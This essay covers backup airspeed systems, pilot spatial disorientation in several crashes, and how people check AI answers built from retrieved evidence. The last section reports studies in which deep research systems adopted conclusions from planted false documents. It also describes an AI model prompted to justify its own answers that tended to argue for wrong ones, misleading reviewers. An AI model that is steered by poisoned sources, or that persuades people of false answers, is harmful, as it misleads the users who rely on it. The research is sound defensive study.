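The computer can use sea-level density at any altitude because airspeed indicators are calibrated for that density. It therefore doesn't need static pressure either. In a turn or a pull-up, the wing carries more than the aircraft's weight, so the computer multiplies *W* by the load factor, which accelerometers measure. At 30° of bank, the load factor is 1.15, and the same lift coefficient corresponds to 278 knots.

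The remaining inputs can still be wrong. If the lift coefficient changes by 0.1 per degree, a typical value, the errors in this example are:

| Error | Computed speed when the true speed is 259 knots |
|---|---|
| Weight 10% too low | 246 knots |
| Vane reads 1° too high | 236 knots |
| Vane reads 1° too low | 290 knots |

A small vane error matters less when the aircraft is slow. At a lift coefficient of 1.0, the true speed is 183 knots, and a vane that reads 1° too high lowers the calculated speed by less than 9 knots. This helps because pilots most need a backup speed near the stall.

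A wrong flap setting can be more dangerous. Suppose the flaps add 0.4 to the lift coefficient, but the computer calculates airspeed as if they were up. It uses a coefficient of 0.5 when the true value is 0.9, and displays 259 knots when the aircraft is flying at 193.

### Flying by pitch and thrust

The simplest substitute for an airspeed reading is to set a known pitch attitude and thrust and wait for the speed to settle. In level flight, pitch equals the angle of attack, so the lift equation gives only one steady speed for a given weight and flap setting. Thrust must match the drag at that speed, or the aircraft will climb, descend or change speed. Tables of pitch and thrust settings in effect list solutions to the lift equation calculated in advance.

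The ATSB lists the settings that A330 pilots had to know by heart for use when they doubted that they could fly safely:

| Height | Pitch | Thrust |
|---|---|---|
| Until the normal thrust reduction after take-off (1,500 feet on this flight) | 15° | Maximum |
| From there to 10,000 feet | 10° | Climb |
| Above 10,000 feet | 5° | Climb |

Pilots also disconnect the autopilot and automatic thrust and switch off the flight director. The rough pitch and thrust settings keep the aircraft safe for a few minutes. The crew then levels off and uses a more exact table, which lists pitch and thrust by weight, altitude and configuration (Barthe, 2007, in Airbus's safety magazine).

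The method needs no sensor outside the aircraft, but it has limits. An aircraft that is already slow takes time to accelerate, and pitch equals angle of attack only in level flight. On Air France 447, the nose was 16° up while the angle of attack was about 61°.

Pitch and thrust can also reveal that an airspeed reading is false. Boeing's *767 Operations Manual* (1999) lists a speed or altitude that does not match the pitch and thrust as the first sign of unreliable airspeed. It also lists simultaneous overspeed and stall warnings, which had confused the Birgenair and Aeroperú crews in 1996.

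### Airbus's coloured scale and its successor

An Airbus vice-president told FlightGlobal that the company developed the backup speed scale after cases in which A330s and A340s could not isolate false air data. The scale has been an option on both types since 2006, and its reported price in 2010 was about €300,000 per aircraft. It shows coloured bands instead of an exact speed, and the pilot adjusts pitch and thrust to keep a pointer in the green band. At low altitude, a wing with a given flap setting stalls at nearly the same angle of attack whatever the aircraft weighs, so the scale can show the margin above the stall without weight data.

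Crews may use the scale only below 25,000 feet. Remus T (2013), in *The Airbus Back Up Speed Scale (BUSS)*, a discussion on a pilots' forum, quotes the manual's instruction to leave one air data computer on above that height, so that the scale does not appear, and to fly by the pitch and thrust tables. A reply attributes this limit to Mach number. This makes sense because the stalling angle falls as Mach number rises, and the scale has no Mach number once the air data is off, so it could show green when the wing was close to stalling.

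A computed speed also needs a correction for Mach number. In the BEA's example of an A330 at 35,000 feet with a true airspeed of 461 knots, the lift equation with sea-level density gives about 257 knots. A working indicator shows 272 knots because air compresses as it enters the probe.

The newer version, called digital backup speed, works at all altitudes. Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* explains that the system calculates a numerical airspeed from angle of attack, weight and load factor, accurate to within 15 knots. The display strikes through the last digit to show that the speed is approximate. Each pilot can turn the backup on or off with a button, which is useful in icing because most blockages are temporary. A message on the central screen shows the crew which air data sources are good.

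The upgraded autopilot can also use the calculated speed, and it no longer needs two matching airspeeds. It can stay on with one, which it checks against the calculated backup, or with the backup alone. If it loses the backup too, it can still hold height and heading with the flaps and landing gear up. On the A350, the displays switch to a good source automatically. In *Airspeed information, whatever the conditions* (2025), Airbus adds that the engines can also supply an airspeed and are less sensitive to debris than a pitot tube.

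Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) reports that 31% of A320 family aircraft and 11% of A330s have the digital backup, and that it activates more than once a day across the fleet. Many of these activations may be brief and harmless, but they show that airspeed problems are still common. The upgrade is mostly software and usually takes less than five hours to install, so difficulty is a weak justification for its low uptake on the A330.

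### Boeing's synthetic airspeed and the MAX

The Boeing 787 continuously calculates a synthetic airspeed from angle of attack and inertial data. It compares this with the voted airspeed, the single value that its computers derive from three pitot-static systems. The comparison matters because both pilots normally see the voted value, so they cannot find an error in it by comparing their displays.

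This system faced conditions much like those of Air France 447 on 21 December 2015, when ice crystals affected all three pitot-static systems on a Jetstar 787 at 40,000 feet north of Darwin. The ATSB found that the voted airspeed was erratic for about 17 seconds and fell far below the synthetic value. Within five seconds the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls went into a reduced mode. The crew received an "airspeed unreliable" message. The captain took over, and the pilots set pitch and thrust from a table, which also helped them identify the most accurate speed. They made no large control movements. The airspeed recovered, but the reduced mode stayed on until landing, so they flew to Darwin by hand.

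The comparison does not always warn pilots soon enough. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2016) reports that a 787 could display a false low speed before its systems detected the fault. In one case a pilot overrode the autopilot and pushed the nose down hard, although the real speed was still high. Such a push can overload the structure, so the FAA ordered a new procedure telling pilots to avoid it. Boeing later changed the software so that the controls stay heavier after a sudden drop in airspeed.

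Later 737 MAX models must have an additional source of angle-of-attack data, but it does not have to be another vane. A computer can use weight and airspeed in the lift equation to find the lift coefficient, and from that the angle of attack. It can also find the angle by subtracting the flight path angle from the pitch.

The FAA certified the largest model, the MAX 10, on 20 October 2026 with what Boeing calls an enhanced angle-of-attack system. ATC News' *U.S. FAA certifies Boeing 737-10, largest member of 737 MAX family* (2026) reports Boeing's statement that the system will become standard across the MAX family. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that any 737 newly certificated from October 2027 must have protection against false angle-of-attack data, and existing MAX aircraft must have it by October 2029. They must also give pilots a way to silence stall and overspeed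 warnings. Boeing expected the first MAX 10 deliveries within months of certification, so the system has little or no record in airline service.

### Would they have helped Air France 447?

Air France 447, which had no backup speed scale, is a poor illustration of the scale's value, though the ATSB cites it as one. The aircraft was 10,000 feet above the scale's limit, and the probes cleared within about a minute, whereas the Malaysia Airlines crew took eight minutes to get from the start of the procedure to the scale.

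Digital backup speed would probably have helped much more. An error of 15 knots is small when an iced probe can make 272 knots read as 97. The upgraded autopilot might also have stayed on, so the pilots would not have had to switch suddenly to hand flying, which is when the flying pilot first pulled back. Airbus now offers a limit on nose-up pitch in the A330's reduced control mode too, which might have slowed the approach to the stall, but it reports that 0% of A330s have this limit.

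A 787-style system would have alerted the Air France crew to the false airspeed within seconds, but the alert alone would have helped little, because the crew said the airspeed was false themselves after 11 seconds. A usable speed would have helped more if they had believed it, though they did not recover even when all three displays were correct again.

Flying by set values of pitch and thrust could have saved the aircraft with the equipment it had. In the BEA's simulation without stick movements, the aircraft stayed close to level flight. Even the memorized 5° pitch setting, twice the normal cruise attitude, was less than half the 11° that the pilot reached in the first ten seconds.

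### How crews have coped

The Brisbane flight allows a rough comparison because one crew flew first without the scale and then with it. They never came close to a stall, though they probably exceeded the speed limit for the flaps or landing gear slightly and briefly about twice. They had therefore flown safely by pitch and thrust for most of 12 minutes before using the scale, even without the prescribed settings. The ATSB judged that the scale then "almost certainly" gave them a significantly lower workload than the tables. That is plausible, but it concerns only one crew. They also had a controller reading out ground speeds, and both pilots had practised with the scale in a simulator earlier that year.

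The Jetstar crew's success is also weak evidence for synthetic airspeed, because thirteen A330 and A340 crews had come through similar failures without it. Some of those failures lasted much longer.

Other cases suggest that crews have more trouble recognising the fault than flying without an airspeed reading. In 2015, debris in the pitot probes of an A320 near Perth gave the crew three false airspeeds at various times. They thought the angle-of-attack data was at fault and mistook a genuine stall warning for a false one, though they landed safely. Airbus told the ATSB that in such a case its newer system should show a red warning that all speeds are uncertain. The Air France crew had no message about the airspeed during the first minute, when they most needed one.

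Pilots also have trouble recognizing unreliable airspeed on the runway. Airbus received 55 reports of unreliable airspeed during take-off between January 2020 and March 2021, many from aircraft that had been in storage during the pandemic. Crews continued 19 of those take-offs. Data from 17 of the 19 show only one speed flag and one other alert before 80 knots, so most of these crews had less warning than the pilots at Brisbane.

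Simulator results can also make any of these aids look more effective than it is if the pilots expect the fault. The ATSB cites research by Casner and colleagues in which pilots took almost nine times as long to respond to an unexpected stall as to an expected one.

Even when a crew switches to the right airspeed source, the automation may keep using the wrong one. In 2009 the pilots of a Boeing 757 leaving Accra, Ghana, correctly identified a blocked probe on the captain's side. They switched the captain's display to another source and engaged the first officer's autopilot. The flight management computers kept using the false speed, detected an overspeed and commanded the nose up. The crew disconnected the autopilot and returned safely.

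### When the backup fails with the primary

The backup worked at Brisbane because the covers had blocked the pitot probes but not the angle-of-attack vanes. Ice can affect both. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2017-0257R1* (2018) warned that if ice affected two vanes on an A320-family aircraft at the same time, the backup speed scale could give false information. Airbus had developed the scale partly for extreme icing, so it could be wrong in the conditions where crews were most likely to need it. EASA's remedy was an extra procedure in the flight manual, which helps only if the crew can tell that the vanes have frozen, and the crew of XL Airways 888T had not noticed that two of theirs had.

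An airspeed estimated from engine data would not depend on the vanes, but ice crystals can harm engines too. A directive already required the Jetstar 787 to avoid ice-crystal weather because of the risk to its engines.

The original scale also replaces pressure altitude with GPS altitude, which is sensible when the static ports are suspect but exposes the crew to false satellite signals. Digital backup speed and the pitch and thrust tables both depend on the aircraft's weight, so if the crew entered it wrongly, the two can agree on a wrong speed.

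Software can create a common cause of error even when the sensors are separate. An angle of attack derived from airspeed cannot check a synthetic airspeed, and a synthetic airspeed calculated from a faulty angle-of-attack vane cannot show that the vane is wrong. Pitch and flight path measured by inertial units could provide an independent check, but only if the designers keep airspeed out of that calculation.

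## The pilot's own senses as a backup: Atlas Air 3591 and spatial disorientation

Every backup described so far is another piece of equipment. Pilots also have their eyes, their sense of balance and the feel of the seat, none of which depends on a pitot probe, an angle-of-attack vane or a satellite. If a pilot in cloud could feel which way was up, that feeling would be an independent check on the attitude display.

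### What the inner ear measures

Stott (2013), in *Orientation and disorientation in aviation*, describes two kinds of motion sensor in the inner ear. One kind, the semicircular canals, senses rotation. Each canal is a ring of fluid with a flexible membrane across it. When the head starts to turn, the fluid lags behind and bends the membrane, and nerve cells signal how far it has bent. During the short turns of everyday life, this signal accurately reflects how fast the head is turning. But if the rotation continues at a steady speed, the membrane slowly springs back and the sensation fades. When the rotation stops, the membrane bends the other way and the person feels a turn in the opposite direction.

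People may never feel a slow rotation. In the laboratory, they notice a rotation that builds up over less than ten seconds only when it exceeds about 2.5° per second, and the threshold is probably much higher for a distracted pilot. An aircraft rolling at 2° per second, below even the laboratory threshold, reaches a 30° bank in 15 seconds.

The otolith organs sense tilt and straight-line acceleration. They contain tiny crystals resting on hair cells, and the crystals shift both when the head tilts back and when the body speeds up. The otoliths cannot tell the two apart. As an aircraft accelerates, the seat pushes the pilot upwards against gravity, *g*, and forwards with the acceleration, *a*. Without a view outside, the pilot takes the combined push as vertical, so the nose seems to have risen by an angle *θ*, where

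tan *θ* = *a*/*g*

At 0.2 *g*, which adds about 4 knots every second, *θ* is about 11°.

Lowering the nose to correct this makes the illusion worse. The aircraft gains speed faster, and as its path curves downwards, the upward push on the pilot weakens. If that push falls to half its normal value, the same 0.2 *g* feels like a tilt of 22°. Stott describes a type of accident recognised in the Second World War, in which aircraft took off on dark nights and flew into the ground at a shallow angle beyond the runway.

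A steady turn feels level for a related reason. The lift on the wings pushes the occupants at right angles to the cabin floor, whatever the bank. If the bank grows slowly to 30° while the lift stays equal to the aircraft's weight, the pilot feels a normal weight pressing straight into the seat. But only 87% (cos 30°) of the lift is now holding the aircraft up, and it begins to sink. The nose drops and the speed builds. Pulling back without levelling the wings tightens the turn, which leads to what pilots call a graveyard spiral.

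A more sensitive otolith would not solve this, because accelerometers would give the same reading, as Stott points out. An aircraft's inertial unit avoids the problem by also using gyroscopes, which detect rotations too slow for a person to feel.

### Atlas Air 3591

On 23 February 2019, a Boeing 767 carrying Amazon freight from Miami was descending towards Houston with the autopilot and automatic thrust engaged. The first officer was flying. According to the NTSB's *Rapid Descent and Crash into Water* (2020), he probably had a hand on the speedbrake lever, as the airline's procedures required. Light turbulence then probably knocked his wrist or watch against a switch that starts a go-around, the climb away from an abandoned landing. The aircraft was 40 miles from the airport at about 6,300 feet, and probably in cloud. The mode labels on both pilots' displays changed, but neither noticed.

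| Seconds after the switch | What happened | What the first officer probably felt |
|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | Thrust rose, the nose went from 1° down to 4° up, and the speedbrakes came in | Levelling off, then the nose rising |
| 6–11 | He pushed the nose down; forward acceleration peaked at 0.27 *g* | The nose rising further |
| 13–14 | He said "oh", then "whoa" | Perhaps tumbling backwards |
| 15 | The captain began pulling back while he kept pushing | Falling |
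| 17–20 | He said the aircraft was stalling | Falling |
| 25 | The aircraft came out of the cloud at about 3,000 feet, and both pilots apparently pulled back | |
| 32 | It hit a marsh at over 400 knots | |

By the formula, 0.27 *g* alone would feel like a tilt of about 15°. The nose went down to 49° below the horizon. When the first officer said they were stalling, the airspeed was above 250 knots, and the stick shaker never activated. The NTSB found no evidence of a fault in any of his sources of airspeed or pitch. One of his displays had a problem less than a minute and a half before the go-around, but he had reset it and both pilots were satisfied. The crew therefore had correct instruments throughout, and the false information came from the first officer's body.

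The captain had been setting up the approach and talking to the controller. He took hold of the column after 15 seconds but never announced that he was taking control, so the two pilots pushed and pulled against each other for about ten seconds. The same accelerations were also acting on the captain's inner ear. A manoeuvre can mislead both pilots even though their senses are separate, just as ice from the same cloud can affect three separate probes.

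The crew also had no terrain warning. In a simulation by the manufacturer, the warning computer rejected the radio altitude for three seconds because it was changing implausibly fast, and the plane crashed before an alert would have sounded. The crash killed both pilots and a third pilot travelling in the cockpit.

### Training and hiring

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the first officer's inappropriate response to the accidental go-around. It accepted that such illusions can affect any pilot, but concluded that he had fundamental weaknesses in flying aptitude and in coping with stress. An instructor at a previous airline said that when something unexpected happened in the simulator, the first officer became extremely anxious and pushed buttons without thinking. He had left two airlines without completing initial training and did not mention either airline to Atlas.

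Two months before Atlas hired the first officer, he had failed to qualify as a captain at another airline. Its records described him as "returning to FO" (first officer), and neither the agency that screened them nor Atlas's personnel staff recognised this as a warning sign. At Atlas he failed his first practical test on the 767, then passed four days later. The NTSB also criticised the FAA for taking too long to set up a pilot records database required by a 2010 law.

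Other crews' experience partly supports this emphasis on the individual. A NASA database of voluntary reports contained 11 accidental go-arounds on other aircraft types between 1990 and 2017. Every crew corrected the problem, though crews who crash do not file such reports.

The NTSB also recommended that the FAA study whether airliners could use a system from fighter aircraft that automatically steers the plane away from the ground. Such a system could act even when both pilots are disoriented.

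### A bank too slow to feel: Flash Airlines 604

Flash Airlines 604, a Boeing 737, took off from Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, before dawn on 3 January 2004 and crashed into the Red Sea two and a half minutes later, killing all 148 people aboard. The plane was supposed to make a climbing left turn. The Egyptian Ministry of Civil Aviation's *Factual Report of Investigation of Accident* records that the autopilot engaged for about three seconds and disconnected, after which the plane slowly rolled from a left bank into a right one.

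The aircraft was banked about 12° to the right when the captain remarked on what it had done. Over the next 12 seconds or so the bank increased to 17°, an average roll of only 0.4° a second. The first officer said, "Turning right, sir," and the captain replied, "What?" When the bank had reached almost 30°, he was still asking how they could be turning right. He then steered mostly further to the right while repeatedly calling for the autopilot, which never engaged, and the bank reached 111°.

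*U.S. Summary Comments on Draft Final Report of Aircraft Accident* cites American and French studies of what the crew would have felt. The crew would have sensed little or no change in bank until it passed 30° to the right. After that, they would have felt less bank than there was, and might briefly have felt a slight bank to the left. The coast's lights were behind them, so only the instruments could show the plane's true attitude.

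The first officer was evidently reading his instruments correctly. He called out "overbank" several times but did not take control. He was 25, with about 800 flight hours, while the captain was a retired air force general with about 7,400. Sustained correction began 17 seconds after the two pilots spoke about the right turn, which was too late to recover the plane.

The final Egyptian report called the cause uncertain and pointed to possible technical faults, while the American and French investigators each blamed the captain's disorientation, FlightGlobal reported. The head of Egypt's civil aviation authority accepted that the captain might have become disorientated, but called this a reaction to "some previous happening", according to FlightGlobal's *Egyptians highlight variety of possible technical failings*.

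The American case is stronger. The recorded aileron movements explain the aircraft's motion, and some were much faster than a runaway trim motor could produce. Investigators could not fully rule out two faults, but they easily controlled both in a simulator. Boeing advised the US team and had an interest in clearing its aircraft, but the French reached the same conclusion independently. Something probably did distract the captain beforehand, and the US team suggests it was an unexpected change of autopilot mode, which was normal operation of the system.

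Something similar happened to Kenya Airways 507, another 737, after it left Douala, Cameroon, on a dark night in 2007. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a slow right roll that lasted nearly a minute while neither the pilots nor the autopilot was flying. When the bank warning sounded, the captain's inputs made the roll worse.

### Experiments with pilots

*180-Degree Turn Experiment* (Bryan, Stonecipher and Aron, 1954) describes an early test of how pilots cope when they cannot see outside. The 20 pilots, aged 19 to 60, had never flown on instruments. They flew a Beechcraft Bonanza, a light single-engined aircraft, from the University of Illinois. They wore blue goggles, which together with amber panels over the windows blocked their view. The researchers also covered the artificial horizon, the gyroscopic heading indicator and the vertical speed indicator. The pilots still had airspeed,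 altitude, a compass and a needle showing the rate of turn.

An instructor stopped each trial once the aircraft reached a dangerous condition, such as a stall, a bank over 45° or excessive speed. Nineteen of the 20 pilots entered a graveyard spiral, and the other pulled the nose up towards a stall. The pilots took an average of 178 seconds to reach a dangerous condition, with times ranging from 20 seconds to 8 minutes. Seven reached it within 65 seconds.

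The researchers then taught the pilots a routine for turning back out of cloud. The first step was to let go of the control column, so that the aircraft's own stability held the pitch, and keep the turn needle centred with the rudder. The pilots averaged about two hours of simulated instrument flying in total. In the final test, with the same instruments covered, they succeeded in 59 of 60 trials. Two pilots then tried to smooth out the aircraft's pitching by hand and made it worse.

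The experiment was small, had no comparison group and used a difficult aircraft loaded to be as unstable as the rules allowed. The average measures the time until the aircraft reached a dangerous condition, not until it crashed. The pilots had some instruments, so the experiment did not test their senses alone. But it shows that on their first attempt, the pilots had the information they needed but didn't know how to use it.

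Experienced pilots are less easily misled, but they can still make mistakes. Van den Hoed, Landman and colleagues (2020), in *Leans Illusion in Hexapod Simulator Facilitates Erroneous Responses to Artificial Horizon*, tested 18 airline pilots in a moving simulator. The "leans" is a false feeling of bank that can occur when an aircraft rolls too slowly for the pilot to notice and then rolls partly back fast enough to feel. To create it, the researchers tilted the cabin imperceptibly, kept it tilted with the displays dark, and then quickly rolled it upright. A second later the artificial horizon reappeared, and the pilot had to level the wings at once.

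| What the pilot felt | What the display showed | First inputs in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|
| No roll | 30° bank | 6.9% |
| A roll one way | 30° bank the other way | 19.4% |
| A roll one way | Wings level | 0% |

The last row shows that the pilots were reacting to more than what they felt. The false sensation seems to have made them misread a correct display. On an ordinary artificial horizon, the horizon line moves and the aircraft symbol stays still, so a hurried pilot can mistake the line for the wings. A misleading sense of balance can therefore make the main instrument less useful.

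On their first run with the opposite roll, seven of the 18 pilots made the error, but none did on the fourth. Pilots with over 10,000 flight hours did no better than those with fewer than 5,000. The errors were small and the pilots corrected them quickly, and the instruction to respond immediately probably made them more common. In earlier research that van den Hoed and colleagues cite, non-pilots in a real aircraft did much worse, making errors 58% of the time when the display contradicted what they felt and 63% when it showed wings level.

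### Independent but often wrong

The inner ear is independent of the aircraft's sensors, so a frozen vane or a failed inertial unit does not affect it. But independence does not make it accurate, because it has errors of its own, which occur whether the display is right or wrong.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attitude display is wrong on 10 of every million flights in cloud. The pilot's sensations conflict with the display 80% of the time when it is wrong and 5% of the time when it is correct. Over a million flights, pilots would feel a conflict 8 times when the display is wrong and about 50,000 times when it is correct. Pilots who feel that the display is wrong would therefore be right about once in 6,250 times, so following the feeling would be disastrous, even though it accompanies most display faults.

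False sensations are common. *Spatial disorientation and countermeasure training for next-generation aircraft* (2026) compares surveys from four air forces. Depending on the survey, 41% to 92% of respondents reported the leans, and 14% to 44% reported a false sense of pitching up. These figures count people who had ever noticed an illusion, not how often it happened or endangered a flight.

Disoriented pilots also often feel that everything is normal. Stott cites a study of UK military accidents from 1983 to 2002, in which 85% of the accidents involving disorientation had become inevitable before the crew recognised that they were disoriented. He also describes a pilot who lost all inner-ear balance function after taking an antibiotic, and who flew Royal Air Force transport aircraft successfully for ten years before doctors diagnosed the loss. One case proves little, but it suggests that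 a trained pilot can manage without this sense.

### When feel, sound and the view outside help

The inner ear detects quick changes best. On West Air Sweden 294, the captain's display falsely showed the nose rising at about 6° a second. A real rotation that fast is well above the threshold at which people detect rotation in the laboratory, and such a sharp pull-up would normally press pilots into their seats. The absence of these sensations was good evidence that the display was wrong. But the captain had only seconds to notice it, and pilots learn to disregard what they feel, which is nearly always right.

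Feel and sound are better at showing a pilot that something has changed than at showing what has changed. The Atlas first officer probably heard and felt a real increase in thrust, and retracted the speedbrakes as he would have done on levelling off. On Air France 447, the buffet was also real, but the pilots could have taken it for a sign of excessive speed. A jolt, a vibration or a change in engine noise can be a useful prompt to look at the instruments.

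A clear view outside is much better. Stott reports that the leans disappear as soon as a pilot can see outside clearly, and the Atlas pilots apparently began pulling up together as they came out of the cloud. Bryan and colleagues mention another Illinois experiment in which a relatively inexperienced pilot could fly reasonably safely with only a very limited view.

But the view has to include a real horizon or enough of the ground. Whiteout removed the useful detail at Mount Erebus, and a few isolated lights at night can be just as misleading. Stott describes a helicopter approaching a North Sea oil platform in the dark, with fog nearby and no horizon. A helicopter feels level at almost any pitch, because its rotor pushes the occupants straight up from the floor. The nose rose to 22° without the pilots feeling it, so they misjudged where the platform's lights were. They thought they were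 high above the platform and about to overshoot it. Instead, they hit the sea about 300 metres short, though everyone survived.

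## Checking an AI answer against evidence the AI selected

A pilot who comes out of cloud can compare the attitude display with the real horizon. Someone reviewing an AI system's answer can likewise look up the facts elsewhere, but many systems now supply evidence with their answers, and checking that evidence is quicker. A reviewer who checks only that evidence relies on the system for both the answer and the means of checking it.

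### How the system gathers its evidence

Many AI systems fetch documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, point out that users often get a few sentences with no view of the sources behind them. The system typically works in four steps:

1. It turns the question into one or more search queries.
2. A search engine ranks documents or passages by how well they match, and the system keeps some from near the top.
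3. The system puts that text into the model's context, the material the model works from as it writes.
4. The model writes an answer from this retrieved context and from what it learned in training.

"Deep research" systems repeat these steps many times before writing a long report. Some compress what they read into notes and write the report from those (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Is Deep Research Reliable?*). An error in the notes can then reach the report even if the original page was correct.

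Suppose someone asks an AI for the highest safe dose of a drug for a patient. A search query that leaves out the patient's kidney disease will probably miss the warning about it. The search engine may rank an outdated page first. The retrieved passage may end just before an exception, or the AI may copy the number wrongly. A reviewer who compares the answer with the passage will catch only the copying mistake.

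| What the reviewer has | Errors it can reveal | Errors that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | Contradictions, or conflict with what the reviewer already knows | Most others |
| An AI explanation | Faulty reasoning | Misquoted or omitted evidence |
| The retrieved passages | Claims that the passages do not support | Exceptions elsewhere in the source |
| The whole source | Text taken out of context | A false or outdated source |
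| A fresh search | Claims that other sources contradict | Errors that other sources repeat |

The retrieved context is a shared input, because the system writes its answer from it and the reviewer checks the answer against it. This check works well for catching misreadings but poorly for catching a bad choice of sources. The crew of Air New Zealand 901 had the same difficulty when they compared their coordinates with a flight plan that already contained the change.

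### A full article, three passages or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how the kind of evidence affects a reviewer. They split 162 people in the United States, recruited through a crowdsourcing site, into three groups of 54. Each person judged 15 details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as a study's location or main finding. About 30% of the details were wrong, which the researchers had arranged by prompting for plausible but incorrect answers. For a study in Scotland, for example, the wrong location was Alberta, Canada.

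One group could read the full article. Another saw only three paragraphs from it, and the third saw only an AI-written explanation.

The share of wrong answers that people accepted follows from the group averages. If *a* is the share of all answers accepted and *c* the share judged correctly, then with 30% of answers wrong,

wrong answers accepted = ½[1 + (*a* − *c*)/0.3]

For the explanation group, this gives ½[1 + (0.865 − 0.808)/0.3], or about 60%. The last two columns of the table are estimates of this kind:

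| Evidence | Seconds per answer | Judged correctly | All answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 26% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 19% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 60% | 2% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people with an explanation accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as people with the article. This doesn't show in overall accuracy because 70% of the answers were right, so a reviewer could score 70% by accepting everything. If only 5% of answers were wrong and people behaved the same way, the explanation group would score 95% and the passages group 84%, even though the explanation group would still miss most of the errors.

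The researchers told the explanation group that "a different AI" would check each answer, but they used the same model, GPT-OSS:20B, to extract the answers and write the explanations, and their prompt asked it to justify the answer. Although it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong, it usually argued for the answer, and people took this for a second opinion. The crew of Aeroperú 603 made a similar mistake when they took their own transponder's altitude for the controller's measurement. The explanations also raised trust in the AI that had produced the answers to 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the article and 4.3 for the passages.

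People did much better with the passages than with an explanation. Those who saw the passages accepted 84% of correct answers and 19% of wrong ones, a gap of 65 percentage points, compared with under 40 points for those who saw an explanation. The full-article group's gap was also 65 points, so by this measure the two groups told right answers from wrong ones equally well. The passages group took 28% less time, although they were more inclined to reject an answer.

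This is surprising, because the AI's own answer had helped to select the passages. The search method, BM25, ranks paragraphs by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. The query combined the AI's answer with the name of the detail, such as "location of the study". If the answer is Alberta and the article never mentions Alberta, the search finds nothing to support it, and the reviewer can notice the gap. But if the AI gave a place that the article mentions for another reason, the search could return the paragraph about that place and leave out the one with the true location. Real misreadings may often be like this, so testing with invented errors could make the passages look safer than they are.

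Passages also seem to work best for short facts. For lists and summaries, accuracy was highest with the full article, though the difference from the passages was not statistically significant. People given the passages also accepted fewer of these answers, and Irons and colleagues suggest they may have rejected what they could not fully confirm from three paragraphs.

All three articles were sound, so the experiment tested how people handle selected evidence, not false sources. If an article had contained a false figure and the AI had copied it, even someone who read the whole article would probably have accepted the figure. The researchers excluded responses from people who hardly opened the evidence, so the results do not show how often reviewers would look at it.

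### When people open the evidence

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) recorded whether people looked at the evidence behind an AI's verdicts. They showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI verdict of true or false and a figure for the AI's certainty. Two groups also saw a written explanation. The two documents behind each verdict were one click away on the same screen. Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

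Of all participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. But explanations reduced checking. Among participants who had no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one.

Even so, the explanations did not make people significantly more likely to use wrong verdicts. Across all groups, people used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. This seems to conflict with the result from Irons and colleagues, but their explanation group had no source text to check the explanation against. Here people could compare the two, and some said mismatches helped them spot the AI's errors. The tasks also differed, and asking for more research is easier than declaring an answer wrong.

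In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis that includes this experiment, Sun (2026) reports that people agreed with the AI in 50% of trials when they used the evidence and 64% when they didn't. People who already distrusted the AI used the evidence more, so this difference doesn't prove that the evidence made them more cautious.

In ordinary use, far fewer people check. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) found that users hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time on every platform it tested. ChatGPT had the highest rates, with users hovering about 22% of the time and clicking about 12%. The fact-checking participants had been asked to evaluate the AI and did not have to leave the page.

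References can increase trust even if nobody opens them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found that people trusted an answer more when it had citations, even random ones, and less when they checked the citations. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports a large experiment in which links and citations raised trust even when they were wrong or invented.

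Opening a source often helps, but readers can still miss the AI's mistake. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants checked sources for ChatGPT's answers 30 times. In four of those cases, their final answer still matched ChatGPT's wrong answer.

Readers also have to decide whether to believe a source. Warren and colleagues removed the sources' names so that familiar ones would not sway people, and told participants to treat all the documents as reasonably reliable. Some participants still found the documents hard to trust and tried to work out where they came from. They looked at the format, the language and, most often, the use of statistics, although a false document can also contain precise numbers. One participant wrote that they sided with the AI when the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", even though no sources were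 identified on the screen.

### When the source is false or incomplete

In one part of a study by Łajewska and Balog, crowd workers compared two answers to the same question, one based on passages covering several aspects of the topic and the other on passages covering only one. Participants chose the answer they trusted more, then chose again after seeing a note listing points that the narrower answer might have missed. The note moved their preference from the narrower answer to the fuller one in 19 of 100 comparisons.

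The study had only 21 participants, and its conditions were favorable. Participants could see the fuller answer beside the narrower one, whereas most users see only one answer. The notes were also accurate because the researchers controlled which passages were missing, but a system that has failed to find an important document usually cannot warn the reader about it.

No sizeable study appears to have given people an AI answer together with the false document behind it and measured how often they caught the error. The closest is a small test in *Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025), in which four people judged 64 political claims with the help of documents, some of them misleading. The two experts were consistently accurate with or without the documents. The other two knew little about politics and did better with the documents, whereas AI models were easily misled by them. This is encouraging,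 but four people are too few to generalise from, and they were judging claims rather than AI answers.

*Can You Tell Me?* (2026) gave people medical search tasks with a deliberately wrong AI overview, and participants struggled to evaluate what they found online. The researchers had falsified the AI's answer but not its source.

Researchers have tested AI systems on false sources much more thoroughly. Zhu and colleagues wrote false documents for 100 research tasks and added them to the material that deep research systems could search. No report adopted the chosen false conclusion without these documents, but an average of 54.7% did when there was one. Adding more documents or changing their rank in the search results made little difference. Timing mattered much more. When false documents arrived just before the system wrote its report, it adopted their conclusion 85.5% of the time, compared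 with 40.5% when they were there from the start.

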